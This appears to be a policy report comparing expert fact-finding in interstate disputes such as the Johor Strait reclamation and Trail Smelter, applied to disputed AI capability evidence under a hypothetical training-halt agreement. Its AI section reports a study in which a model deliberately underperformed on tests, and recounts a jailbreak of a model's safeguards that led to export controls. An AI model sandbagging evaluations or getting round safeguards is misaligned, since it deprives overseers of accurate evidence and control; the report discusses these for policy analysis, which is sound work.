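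The pending arbitration probably influenced the date of the deal more than its terms. Koh and Lin thought that meeting just before the conference at the Peace Palace had put useful pressure on both delegations. But the governments had asked for the conference themselves, and the arbitrators had not planned to hear the merits that day. After the conference, Malaysia's approval took three and a half months instead of the one month the governments had allowed.

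The report and the low cost of the remedies together best explain why a deal was possible. Warmer relations probably explain why the two sides reached it within six months of the report and didn't spend those months arguing over the experts' weaker findings.

### Tekong after the settlement

Singapore's first difficulty was finding sand. Indonesia, its main supplier, had stopped exports to Singapore in 2003. When a Reuters reporter asked in April 2005 where the sand would come from, Cheong replied that Singapore would do its best to finish on time, but the agreement was subject to the availability of resources. The American embassy thought Singapore was unlikely to revive the project quickly. A Singaporean official told the embassy that the works would continue and that the contractors were responsible for finding materials.

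It is hard to establish from public sources whether Singapore finished the revetment by February 2011, or built the bite and nose to the agreed shape. Jasni and colleagues used satellite mapping to trace changes in Tekong's coastline from 1968 to 2012, and separately reproduced the experts' design for Area D, but did not say whether the new coast matched it. They criticised Singapore on so many other points that they would probably have mentioned a missing bite, but their silence is only weak evidence that Singapore built it.

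Work at Tekong continued long after 2011. In August 2026, the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore was still notifying ships of reclamation there, in *Port Marine Notice 96 of 2026* (2026). The island has several reclamation areas, so the continued work does not mean that Area D is unfinished.

The biggest recent addition to Tekong is at the other end of the island from Area D. In September 2025 Singapore's housing board and its water agency announced that they had completed the main works on the country's first polder, low-lying land that a dyke protects from the sea. It covers about 800 hectares at the island's north-western tip and will provide land for military training (Southeast Asia Construction's *Construction of Singapore's first polder completed* (2025)). A polder needs less fill because the ground inside it can lie below sea level. Singapore's *Written answer by Ministry of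 National Development on policy framework* (2025) put the reduction in sand at close to half.

*800ha reclaimed at Pulau Tekong using poldering method* (2025) reports the housing board's statement that surveys of nearby habitats had found no significant changes after construction, and that sea stars and sponges still lived there. That is encouraging, but the experts' main worry in 2004 was the speed of the current in Calder Harbour, and a habitat survey near the polder cannot show whether it has slowed.

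The joint environment committee outlasted the dispute by many years. Malaysia's science ministry recorded that in 2018 ministers from both countries encouraged further work on water quality and agreed to keep exchanging information on ecology and morphology (MOSTI, 2018). Ministers made the same promise about ecology and morphology in November 2024. Both statements list the promise under a "progress report" but give no results there. The public can see that the exchange has continued, but not whether the seabed is still eroding or has settled into a new shape.

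### Forest City

The two countries' roles reversed in March 2014, when work began on Forest City, a Malaysian development on reclaimed land near the bridge that links western Singapore to Johor. The developers were Country Garden, a Chinese company, and a company owned by the Johor state government. They planned to reclaim about 2,000 hectares, slightly more than Singapore's Tuas View Extension.

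NTS Insight, a publication of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, had already warned in February 2014 that large projects in southern Johor could pollute Singapore's waters from both land and sea. In *The Singapore-Malaysia Land Reclamation Dispute, 2003*, Lye (2015) wrote that Singapore's nature groups worried about damage to the coast. Lye considered the wetlands on both sides of the strait part of one ecosystem.

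The Johor director of Malaysia's environment department said Forest City did not need an environmental impact assessment, because the works under way covered only 19.8 hectares and the rule exempted works of up to 20.2 (The Star's *Reclamation works do not need EIA report*). By that reasoning, a developer could have built the whole project in about a hundred such phases without assessing it. This makes little sense in a strait, where the current depends on the combined shape of everything in the water. Within days, a Johor state official said the developer would have to submit a detailed assessment after all (Eco-Business' *'Forest City' developer asked to submit DEIA report*).

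Singapore now had the same complaint that Malaysia had made in 2002, that its neighbour had started building in shared waters before assessing the effects across the border. Article 206 of UNCLOS helped Singapore less than it had in Hamburg, because Malaysia was now the state that first judged whether to expect serious harm.

Singapore did not take Malaysia to a tribunal. In February 2016 its environment ministry said it was in close contact with Malaysia about reclamation in the strait and was exchanging information through the joint environment committee's network (Malay Mail (2016)). In a joint statement that December, which Hamdan (2016) also covered, ministers from both countries committed to meeting their international obligations on reclamation in the strait.

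This was a better start than the eighteen months of diplomatic notes before the Tekong case. It is less clear whether it changed what anyone built. The ministers' *Joint Press Statement for the 33rd Malaysia-Singapore Annual Exchange of Visits* (Singapore Ministry of Sustainability and the Environment, November 2024) noted only that the countries had exchanged "some information" on reclamation works and discussed their possible effects across the border. The word "some" suggests that at least one government wanted more information.

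By then reclamation was only one of several pressures on the strait. Begum (2024), in *Malaysia, Singapore reaffirm joint efforts to protect marine life in Johor Strait*, also named fish farms and noted that the tide flushes the strait poorly. A forecast of one project's effects is of little use in predicting what happens when others follow. The experts had studied Singapore's two sites, and neither government has announced a second joint study that includes Malaysia's sites.

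### The boundary off Tuas

The two governments did not hold the talks they had promised on the maritime boundary. Malaysiakini reports that the Malaysian side accused Singapore of refusing to negotiate, and that Singapore's High Commission replied that Malaysia had never proposed any negotiations.

The Settlement Agreement made this kind of argument easy. Paragraph 13 committed both states to "amicable negotiations" but did not set a date, name a committee or specify who should send the first invitation. Delay also suited Singapore better than Malaysia, because Singapore had already reclaimed the area at Point 20.

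The dispute returned in late 2018 over port limits, the lines within which a port authority controls shipping. A state normally draws these lines through waters it considers its own, though they are not national borders. Malaysia extended the limits of its port at Johor Bahru in October. Singapore objected, and in December it extended its own limits off Tuas. The two countries' port limits then overlapped, and government ships from both stayed in the area.

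On 14 March 2019 the governments agreed to go back to the old port limits and set up a joint committee to negotiate the boundary. If the committee failed, they would turn to an international third-party procedure. In 2005 the negotiators had neither a body to do this work nor a next step if it failed.

Mahathir had returned as prime minister in May 2018. The port limits dispute began under him, which fits Koh and Lin's view that much depended on who led Malaysia. But he was also in office when the two governments calmed the dispute within five months, without a tribunal.

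## Other expert inquiries in disputes between states

Malaysia and Singapore settled within six months of receiving their experts' unanimous report. Canada and the United States also received a unanimous report in 1931, from a joint commission that had investigated a polluting smelter, but they argued for ten more years. That case, along with disputes over a dam on the Danube and a beach in Central America, helps show how unusual the Johor result was.

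### Trail Smelter, 1928 to 1941

A Canadian company smelted lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. According to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), which reprints the arbitrators' decisions, the plant emitted about 4,700 tons of sulphur a month in 1924 and nearly 10,000 in 1930.

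Canada and the United States first sent the problem to their International Joint Commission, a standing body for boundary questions. In February 1931 it recommended that the company cut the fumes until they did no damage, and assessed compensation up to the end of that year at $350,000. The report did not bind the governments. Canada wanted to adopt it, but the United States objected to its definition of damage, which left out occasional harm from unusual weather. The governments later agreed on the $350,000 and sent the rest of the dispute to three arbitrators, all lawyers. Each government could name a scientist to help the arbitrators. The United States named Reginald Dean, and Canada named Robert Swain, who was also an American.

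By early 1938 the arbitrators had heard months of evidence but still thought they knew too little to set permanent rules for the smelter. They warned the governments that a decision by the deadline would rest on "inadequate and unsatisfactory" data, and the governments gave them until the end of 1940. In April 1938 they awarded the United States $78,000 for damage since 1932, less than 4 per cent of the $2.1 million it had claimed, including interest. They then made Dean and Swain their technical consultants and put the smelter under trial rules.

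The consultants had far more power than the Johor experts. They decided where to put instruments in both countries, and could require the company to report regularly and tell it how to run its plant. If they disagreed, the arbitrators decided. Canada paid for the trial. The smelter kept operating, under temporary limits that the arbitrators set for the first summer. For example, it could release no more than 100 tons of sulphur a day during two periods when crops were especially sensitive.

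The consultants' team used balloons, aircraft and automatic gas recorders, and found that the fumes reached the ground in two ways. On calm summer nights the gas rose about 400 feet above the stacks, levelled out and collected in a layer over the valley. The morning sun warmed the ground and stirred the air, which brought the gas down at about nine or ten o'clock, almost simultaneously along the whole valley. In winter the gas usually drifted along the valley and took between two and eight hours to reach the American town of Northport. A recorder near the smelter could therefore give a useful warning in winter, but in summer the company had to cut its emissions in the early morning, before any recorder showed a problem.

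A study lasting a few months could easily have missed one of these patterns. The trial covered most of three growing seasons and two winters, while the Johor experts had less than a year.

In March 1941 the arbitrators turned the results into permanent rules. These limited the smelter's hourly emissions to between zero and 11 tons of sulphur, depending on the season, time of day, wind and air turbulence. The consultants soon noticed that the limits, which they had meant for the roasting plants, covered every source of sulphur dioxide and could often have shut down the whole smelter. The arbitrators sent the governments a correction in May.

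The arbitrators found no proof of damage in Washington between October 1937 and October 1940. This was not all due to the trial, because the company had also been adding plants that captured sulphur. But lawyers for both governments praised the research, and an American lawyer admitted that until then they had been left "to conjecture" about where the gas went. Other smelters could use the findings after the US Bureau of Mines published Dean and Swain's *Trail smelter. Report submitted to Trail Smelter Arbitral Tribunal* (1944).

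### Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros, from 1992

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build two linked sets of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in 1989, after strong criticism at home, and abandoned it that October. Czechoslovakia then built a substitute, known as Variant C, on its own territory and began damming the river on 23 October 1992. This diverted much of the water into a canal that fed the Gabčíkovo power station, and the old riverbed along the border lost most of its flow.

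Hungary applied to the International Court of Justice the same day, but the court had no jurisdiction unless Czechoslovakia consented. The European Commission mediated instead. The court's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* records that at a meeting in London on 28 October the two sides agreed to send a fact-finding mission that would report within three days. They also agreed that a group of independent experts from the three parties would suggest emergency measures.

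The experts visited the site while construction continued and reported on 23 November. Slovakia filed their report with the court in its *Annexes 1-22* (1994). The report has a chapter on whether the works could be undone, a question on which Singapore and Judge Cot later disagreed with much less evidence. The experts thought most of the structures could in principle be removed, for at least 30 per cent of what they had cost to build. They also described a cheaper "functional reversibility", which meant reopening the river and leaving the new structures in place with their gates open.

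The experts warned that stopping work could itself be dangerous. On 20 October the unfinished structures could let through about 7,000 cubic metres of water a second. The experts estimated that a once-in-a-hundred-years flood would reach 10,600 cubic metres a second in summer and 6,000 in winter, so a short winter pause was safer than a halt of more than a year for arbitration and further studies. The builders would have had to finish more of the works before a long halt.

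Slovakia became independent in January 1993 and took over the dispute. That April, it and Hungary agreed to go to the court and promised to set up a temporary system for sharing the water. Until the system was in place, a state that thought its rights were in danger could ask for consultations and, if necessary, for experts. Both governments agreed not to ask the court for interim measures, the kind of order that produced the Johor study.

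In August 1993 the two governments set up a new group of five experts, one from each state and three chosen by the European Commission, to provide "reliable and undisputed data" and recommend measures. The group delivered a data report on 2 November. On 1 December the Commission's three experts recommended temporary measures, but the governments could not agree on them and did not reach a compromise until 19 April 1995, two and a half years after the damming began.

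Under that compromise, the old riverbed would get an average of 400 cubic metres a second over the year, not counting floods, and the Mosoni Danube, a side branch, would get 43. Hungary would build a low, partly submerged weir to help supply the side channels on its bank. The original joint plan had guaranteed the old bed only 50 cubic metres a second, and 200 in the growing season if necessary. Hungary therefore gained a good deal by holding out, but the river's side channels were short of water in the meantime.

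The governments did use some of the experts' work. In their agreement to go to court, they relied on the 1992 report to describe Variant C. After 1995 they exchanged measurements and measured flows together. They could agree on how much water was in the river, but any water they sent down the old bed could not turn the turbines at Gabčíkovo. The Danube experts had nothing to offer Slovakia in return, whereas the Johor experts had been able to offer the extra land at Area D.

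In its 1997 judgment the court found that both countries had broken their obligations, Hungary by abandoning the works and Czechoslovakia by putting Variant C into operation. It saw no need to decide whose scientific case was stronger. The two governments had to negotiate again, and Slovakia later asked the court for an additional judgment.

### Costa Rica v. Nicaragua, from 2016

The International Court of Justice took a more active part in a case about the maritime boundary between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. The Caribbean boundary had to start where the land boundary met the sea, near the mouth of the San Juan River, but the coast there was eroding and the states disagreed about what was left of it. Nicaragua argued that a channel still ran behind the beach and connected the river to a lagoon. Costa Rica said the channel no longer existed.

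On 31 May 2016 the court decided to get its own expert opinion on the state of the coast. Its president appointed two geomorphologists (scientists who study how landforms develop), Eric Fouache and Francisco Gutiérrez. They visited the coast in December 2016 and March 2017, and reported at the end of April. Both governments could comment on the report, and the judges questioned the experts at a hearing that July.

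The experts found that a channel no longer connected the river to the lagoon. The court relied on this finding in February 2018 when it held that the beach belonged to Costa Rica, while Nicaragua kept the lagoon and the sandbar in front of it. Because the coast was still moving, the judges started the maritime boundary at a fixed point two nautical miles out to sea.

This was the tidiest of the inquiries, and its question was the easiest. The experts had to describe a short stretch of coast as it was, without forecasting what a large construction project would do to it. No construction had to stop while they measured. Neither government had to be persuaded to accept the findings, because the court would give a binding judgment anyway.

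| | Trail | Danube | Costa Rica v. Nicaragua | Johor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the experts | Arbitrators, who appointed the two scientists the governments had named | In 1993, one by each state and three by the European Commission | The court | Two by each government |
| What they could inspect | The smelter's operations, and air and crops in both countries | In 1992, the construction site and data from both sides | The disputed coast, in two visits | Both sides of the strait, through a shared contractor |
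| Did work continue? | Yes, under the consultants' directions | Yes | No works at issue | Yes |
| Time taken | About 29 months of trials | 26 days in 1992 and 97 days in 1993 | 11 months from order to report | 13 months from order to report |
| What became of the findings | Binding rules for the smelter | Compromise after 16 more months | Basis for part of a judgment | Settlement within six months |

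### Ways to bring experts into a case

In most cases each side hires its own experts, as Malaysia and Singapore did for the Hamburg hearing. This is quick, and each government can test the other's evidence. But a judge without scientific training may have to choose between two capable experts who reached opposite conclusions from different data.

Courts can also appoint experts themselves. Article 50 of the statute of the International Court of Justice lets the court entrust an inquiry to any person or body it selects, and ITLOS has a similar power under article 82 of its rules. The parties can comment on the resulting report. If ITLOS had used this power in 2003, the new arbitral panel would have inherited experts it had not chosen. ITLOS instead ordered the governments to set up the group, so it did not have to supervise the study.

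The Commonwealth's *The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and Dispute Settlement* describes a less familiar option under article 289 of UNCLOS. In a dispute that depends on scientific or technical matters, a court or tribunal can choose at least two experts in those matters to sit with it without a vote. Dean and Swain did much the same job for the Trail arbitrators before the trial period. The arrangement helps judges understand the evidence as they hear it and ask better questions. But the parties may never learn what the experts told the judges in private, so they cannot correct a mistake.

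Annex VIII of UNCLOS goes further and lets experts serve as arbitrators, through special arbitration of disputes about fisheries, the marine environment, marine research and navigation. Each side names two of the five members, preferably from lists of experts in the field, and the parties try to agree on the fifth, who serves as president. The two states can also agree at any time to ask such a panel only to establish the facts. Its findings are then conclusive between them unless they agree otherwise. If both states ask, the panel can also make recommendations, which are not binding.

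An Annex VIII panel was, in principle, close to what Malaysia and Singapore needed. It would have resembled the Johor group with a fifth member added, and neither government could have gone back to its own studies after losing. That restriction is probably also why a government might hesitate to agree to such a panel. Singapore could accept a joint study more easily in 2003 because it kept the right to reject the results.

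### Who decides what harm is "significant"?

Treaties often forbid "significant" or "serious" harm. A scientist can measure how much faster a current runs or how many trees have died, but deciding whether harm is significant or serious also requires a judgment about how much damage a neighbouring state should have to put up with. Some lawyers worry that judges who appoint experts will end up leaving that judgment to the experts.

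In 2010, judges of the International Court of Justice disagreed about whether the court should have appointed its own experts in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on their shared river. The court weighed the two sides' conflicting studies itself and found that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented. They thought the court could not assess such evidence properly without its own experts, and that scientific findings might be indispensable for deciding what a term like "significant" damage means in a particular case. Judge Yusuf, who largely agreed with the result, also regretted that the court had not appointed experts. He thought they would only clarify the facts, leaving the court to decide what those facts meant in law, and so would not threaten the judges' role.

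The Trail arbitrators decided the legal question themselves, at least at first. They held that a state must not allow fumes from its territory to injure another state when "the case is of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. They then defined the damage the smelter had to avoid as whatever an American court would compensate in a private lawsuit. The consultants worked out how much sulphur the plant could release without causing such damage.

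But the arbitrators gave scientists considerable power over the smelter's future rules. From 1943 either government could ask to change or suspend them. If the other refused, each would appoint a scientist, and if those two disagreed they would choose a third. If they could not agree on the third, the president of the American Chemical Society would choose. The scientists' decision would be final, and no lawyer would take part. This was reasonable for adjusting emission limits to new equipment, but it would be much harder to defend if the scientists had to decide how much damage to its orchards a country must tolerate.

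Judges legally have the final say, but a judge who appoints two specialists because the evidence is too difficult will rarely feel able to overrule them. What the judge asks them therefore matters more than the power to overrule them. In the Costa Rican case, the court asked about the physical state of a coast, and then interpreted the old treaty and arbitral awards that determined who owned it. ITLOS, by contrast, left the Johor experts to decide which effects were "adverse".

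A court can reduce this problem by asking experts for the size, duration and likelihood of each effect, with margins of error, before asking for an overall grade. The judges, or the governments in a negotiation, can then see what the grade depends on.

### Later interim orders and recent practice

Arbitrators used a similar but more cautious arrangement in 2011, when Pakistan tried to stop India from building the Kishenganga hydroelectric project on a river the two countries share. They allowed most of the work to continue but barred India from building any permanent structures on the riverbed, other than the dam's foundations below the surface, that might prevent it from restoring the river's full flow. India and Pakistan had to inspect the site together periodically and submit a joint report by that December.

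The inspections were meant to check that India obeyed the order, so they did not replace a study of the project's effects. The order was, however, more specific than the ITLOS order on Johor about which work had to stop. The arbitrators identified the part that would be hardest to undo and stopped only that part. A comparable order in 2003 might have let Singapore continue everywhere except along the eastern edge of Area D.

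In 2015 a special chamber of ITLOS took a similar approach to oil drilling in waters that both Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire claimed, though it did not order a joint study. It barred Ghana from new drilling and required strict monitoring, but let existing work continue, partly because abandoned equipment could deteriorate and harm the sea. The Danube experts had made much the same point about half-finished dams. Such risks are a good reason for a court to consult engineers before ordering a halt.

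Courts can use scientific evidence more easily when governments have already accepted it. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science. Some of the panel's scientists had met the judges before the hearings. Governments help approve the panel's summaries, so the court did not have to choose between rival experts. But no such body has studied the current beside a particular jetty, so two states that disagree about that current will still need someone to measure it.

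### What went with success

The unanimous 1931 report on Trail is good evidence that agreement among experts is not enough to settle a dispute. The governments still disagreed about what counted as damage, and nobody could make them accept the commission's conclusions. Dean and Swain later succeeded when they advised arbitrators who could turn their advice into binding rules. The Costa Rican experts also reported to a court that was about to decide the case. At Johor the arbitration was only suspended, so both governments knew that if they rejected their own experts' advice, they might have to explain why to the arbitrators.

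The prospect of a judgment cannot be the whole explanation, because the Danube governments also had a court case pending. They had agreed not to ask that court for interim measures, so Hungary had little means of forcing a quick answer while Slovakia ran the dam. The losses each side faced probably mattered more. Singapore could follow the recommendations at modest cost, and the Trail company could keep smelting if it timed its emissions well, but Slovakia would have had to give up electricity.

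The outside experts may not be to blame for the outcome on the Danube, even though the Johor group had none and all its members signed its report. *International Law and the Peaceful Resolution of Disputes* describes a commission that Iceland and Norway set up in 1980 to propose a dividing line for the seabed near the Norwegian island of Jan Mayen. It had one member from each country and an American chairman, and both governments accepted its recommendations. Koh, who wrote the article, thinks that governments underestimate fact-finding as a way to settle disputes. He may be right, but he was Singapore's agent in the Johor case, where fact-finding worked unusually well.

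The cases provide very little evidence about whether stopping the work would have helped, because the Danube works, the smelter and the Johor reclamation all continued while the experts investigated, and in Central America there was no work to stop. The experts in each of the three older cases could visit the disputed site or send a contractor, so differences in access cannot explain why the Danube governments took so much longer to agree.

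These cases are so few and differ in so many ways that almost any feature can be made to look decisive. The sample is also biased toward well-documented inquiries. Lawyers remember Trail because it produced a famous rule about pollution across borders, and officials from Singapore have written at length about a settlement they were pleased with. A joint study that both governments quietly shelved would leave far fewer records to compare.

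## A joint study as interim relief when AI capability evidence is disputed

Suppose several states agree to stop training any AI model that reaches a dangerous capability, such as carrying out AI research without human help. One state then says that another's model has reached such a capability, but the other state denies it and keeps training. Each has test results that support its position, and the longer the training continues, the less a later ruling can undo.

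No such agreement is in force, but the problem resembles the one ITLOS faced in 2003. The main evidence would come from capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do to help judge whether it is dangerous. People already disagree about such evidence even when they define the line the same way.

Anthropic, an American AI company, provided an example in November 2026. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company meets it when its models' abilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it probably already had. She works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and was working from the public version of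 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was a speed-up of about two times, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic could have been below or above the threshold.

### Why two tests of one model can disagree

METR is best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) explained the calculation in March. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is

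p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For 80 per cent reliability the horizon shrinks to h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, for example, that is only about 70 minutes. Two governments could therefore describe the same model as able to do a day and a half's work or little more than an hour's, and both would be right.

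The choice of tasks matters too. METR had about 230 tasks in March, and estimated that the uncertainty from task selection was often a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had published. METR thought a handful of optimisation problems that suited the model explained the gap. A suspicious government might conclude instead that Anthropic had trained the model on the published tasks, though Anthropic told METR that it had not.

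METR also found that changing Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task under 15 minutes lowered the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. A lawyer could use this result in cross-examination to challenge the horizon estimate.

The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons and found that counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the calculation. Governments might therefore agree on how fast AI is improving and still disagree about how capable a particular model is, which they would need to know for a halt agreement.

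*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports another problem with thresholds measured in hours. For AI models, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse on some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. A state alleging danger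 would naturally cite the results on software tasks, while the state denying it would cite those on tasks that call for judgement.

Figures from inside AI companies are lower still. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with horizons that Naam inferred from benchmark scores. At 80 per cent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the tasks. For instance, if some of the companies' tasks were impossible, even an excellent model would score badly. A government could use either set of numbers in good faith, but the two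 sets would lead to opposite conclusions about a halt.

Evaluators also differ in how hard they try. A model usually does better with good tools, carefully written instructions and many attempts, so a quick test may miss what it can do. The state that trained the model has little reason to look hard for a dangerous ability. The accusing state has a strong incentive to look, but may only have access to the public version, whose safeguards block the requests it wants to test.

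A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet arithmetic problems along with documents stating that a high score would have unwelcome consequences for the model, and it deliberately did worse. A low score may therefore mean that a model lacks an ability or that it did not use it. Evaluators can investigate by retraining a copy to do its best, but they need access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

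### Who could examine the evidence now

Several governments have institutes that test AI models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. A wider network of institutes, formed that November, has run joint exercises to compare testing methods. These exercises are useful preparation for a joint study, because many disputes about results come from disagreements over method. But the institutes rely largely on cooperation from developers, and China was not among the network's founding members.

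Two other bodies review existing research. The UN General Assembly set up a 40-member independent scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to produce assessments that inform policy without prescribing it. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a similar purpose. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the 2026 edition as dividing risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects. Either body could help governments agree on what to measure, but neither has the job of entering a data centre to test a model that one state says is dangerous.

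One published proposal for a halt, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), calls for audits of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. But the institutes belong to governments, so a state might distrust an audit by its rival's allies.

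Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It limits the amount of computation used in training, and relies on tracking AI chips and inspecting sites. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure a dangerous ability, so this approach avoids most of the arguments about evaluations. But a fixed limit on computation stops harmless models along with dangerous ones, and needs revision as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

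A joint study would suit an agreement of the first kind, which depends on judging particular models. The United States would also have to let foreigners take part, which may be difficult. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy) explains that a presidential order of 2 June 2026 told the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The government has not published the framework that followed. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

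### The June 2026 withdrawal

Ten days after that order, the American government relied on disputed evidence to force a company to withdraw two models. The dispute was domestic and concerned a model's safeguards more than its underlying abilities, but it is a useful example of how governments and developers handle such evidence in an emergency.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. Tom's Hardware reported that the ban also covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

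The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious it was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller finding, in which the researchers got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

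Anthropic also objected at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, and tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This is strong evidence that the jailbreak added little danger, because an attacker could have used an older model, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose products were off the market.

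The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old safeguards and a new set. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The examiners were therefore the developer, a cloud company that sells access to its models, and an office of the department that had imposed the controls. Each had a stake in the outcome, as the governments in the Johor dispute did. But the Johor experts signed a single report that the public could read, whereas the most detailed public account of the June tests is Anthropic's own.

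The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June (also covered in *Fable's Return and Fallout*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. As at Area D, the dispute ended with a change to the design. Anthropic had by then added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 harder to use for cyber defence.

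Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Critics mostly objected to the procedure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the system as arbitrary and after the fact. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepted that the action may have been legitimate but wanted Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever a government restricts a model. Even a short joint study would have helped, because both sides would have had the evidence in writing and an examiner they had chosen together.

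### Could an international court order a study?

No international court has general power to order two states to study an AI model. ITLOS could order the Johor Strait study in 2003 because Malaysia and Singapore had both joined UNCLOS and accepted its compulsory procedures. A dispute about training AI would fall outside UNCLOS, which governs the sea, and the United States has never joined the convention.

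The International Court of Justice can hear disputes on any subject in international law, order interim measures and appoint experts. But both states must have accepted its jurisdiction, through a treaty, a general declaration or special consent for the case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force. If either refused to consent to a case about AI, the other would need a treaty that covered the dispute. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not give the court jurisdiction, because it leaves disputes between its parties to negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

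The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on a state's duties when it trains a dangerous model. The opinion might clarify the law, but it would not bind the two states or give experts access to a data centre. For now, a study would require both governments' consent, and they could arrange one without a court. An agreement to halt training could remove the need for fresh consent by naming a court and empowering it to order interim measures before an arbitral tribunal is formed, as UNCLOS does.

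### A hypothetical case

This case is invented, and the terms of its order do not come from any published proposal. Two states, Arvania and Belmora, have agreed to stop training any model that can complete half of a set of AI research tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. Belmora says Arvania's newest model can complete half of the tasks that take 60 hours, while Arvania puts the figure at 15 hours. They could both be honest, since each figure is within a factor of two of 30 hours, which is about the uncertainty that METR described in March. Their agreement lets a standing court order interim measures, and Belmora asks it to halt the training.

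The court could adapt the Johor order like this:

| Step | At Johor | For Arvania's model |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | ITLOS, until the arbitrators could act | A court named in the agreement, with a week to decide |
| Mandate | Determine the effects of the works and propose remedies | Measure how often the model succeeds on agreed tasks, with margins of error, and propose remedies |
| Experts | Two named by each government, months after the order | Two named by each government within three days, from a list approved in advance |
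| Access | Joint field work and a shared contractor | Tests in Arvania's data centre, on a saved copy of the model without safeguards |
| Early report | "As soon as possible", with no date | A provisional opinion within 30 days |
| Final report | Within a year | Within 90 days |
| Irreversible acts | No irreversible step towards the stone revetment at Area D | No release or transfer of the weights, and no deletion of saved copies or test records |

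The mandate leaves out the word "dangerous". The two governments settled what counted as dangerous when they chose 40 hours, so the experts only have to measure. Measuring is harder than it looks because someone still has to choose the tasks, so the agreement should specify a large set in advance, with some kept secret. The experts should also run the same tests on older, widely available models, as Anthropic did in June. If those models do equally well, halting Arvania's training would achieve little.

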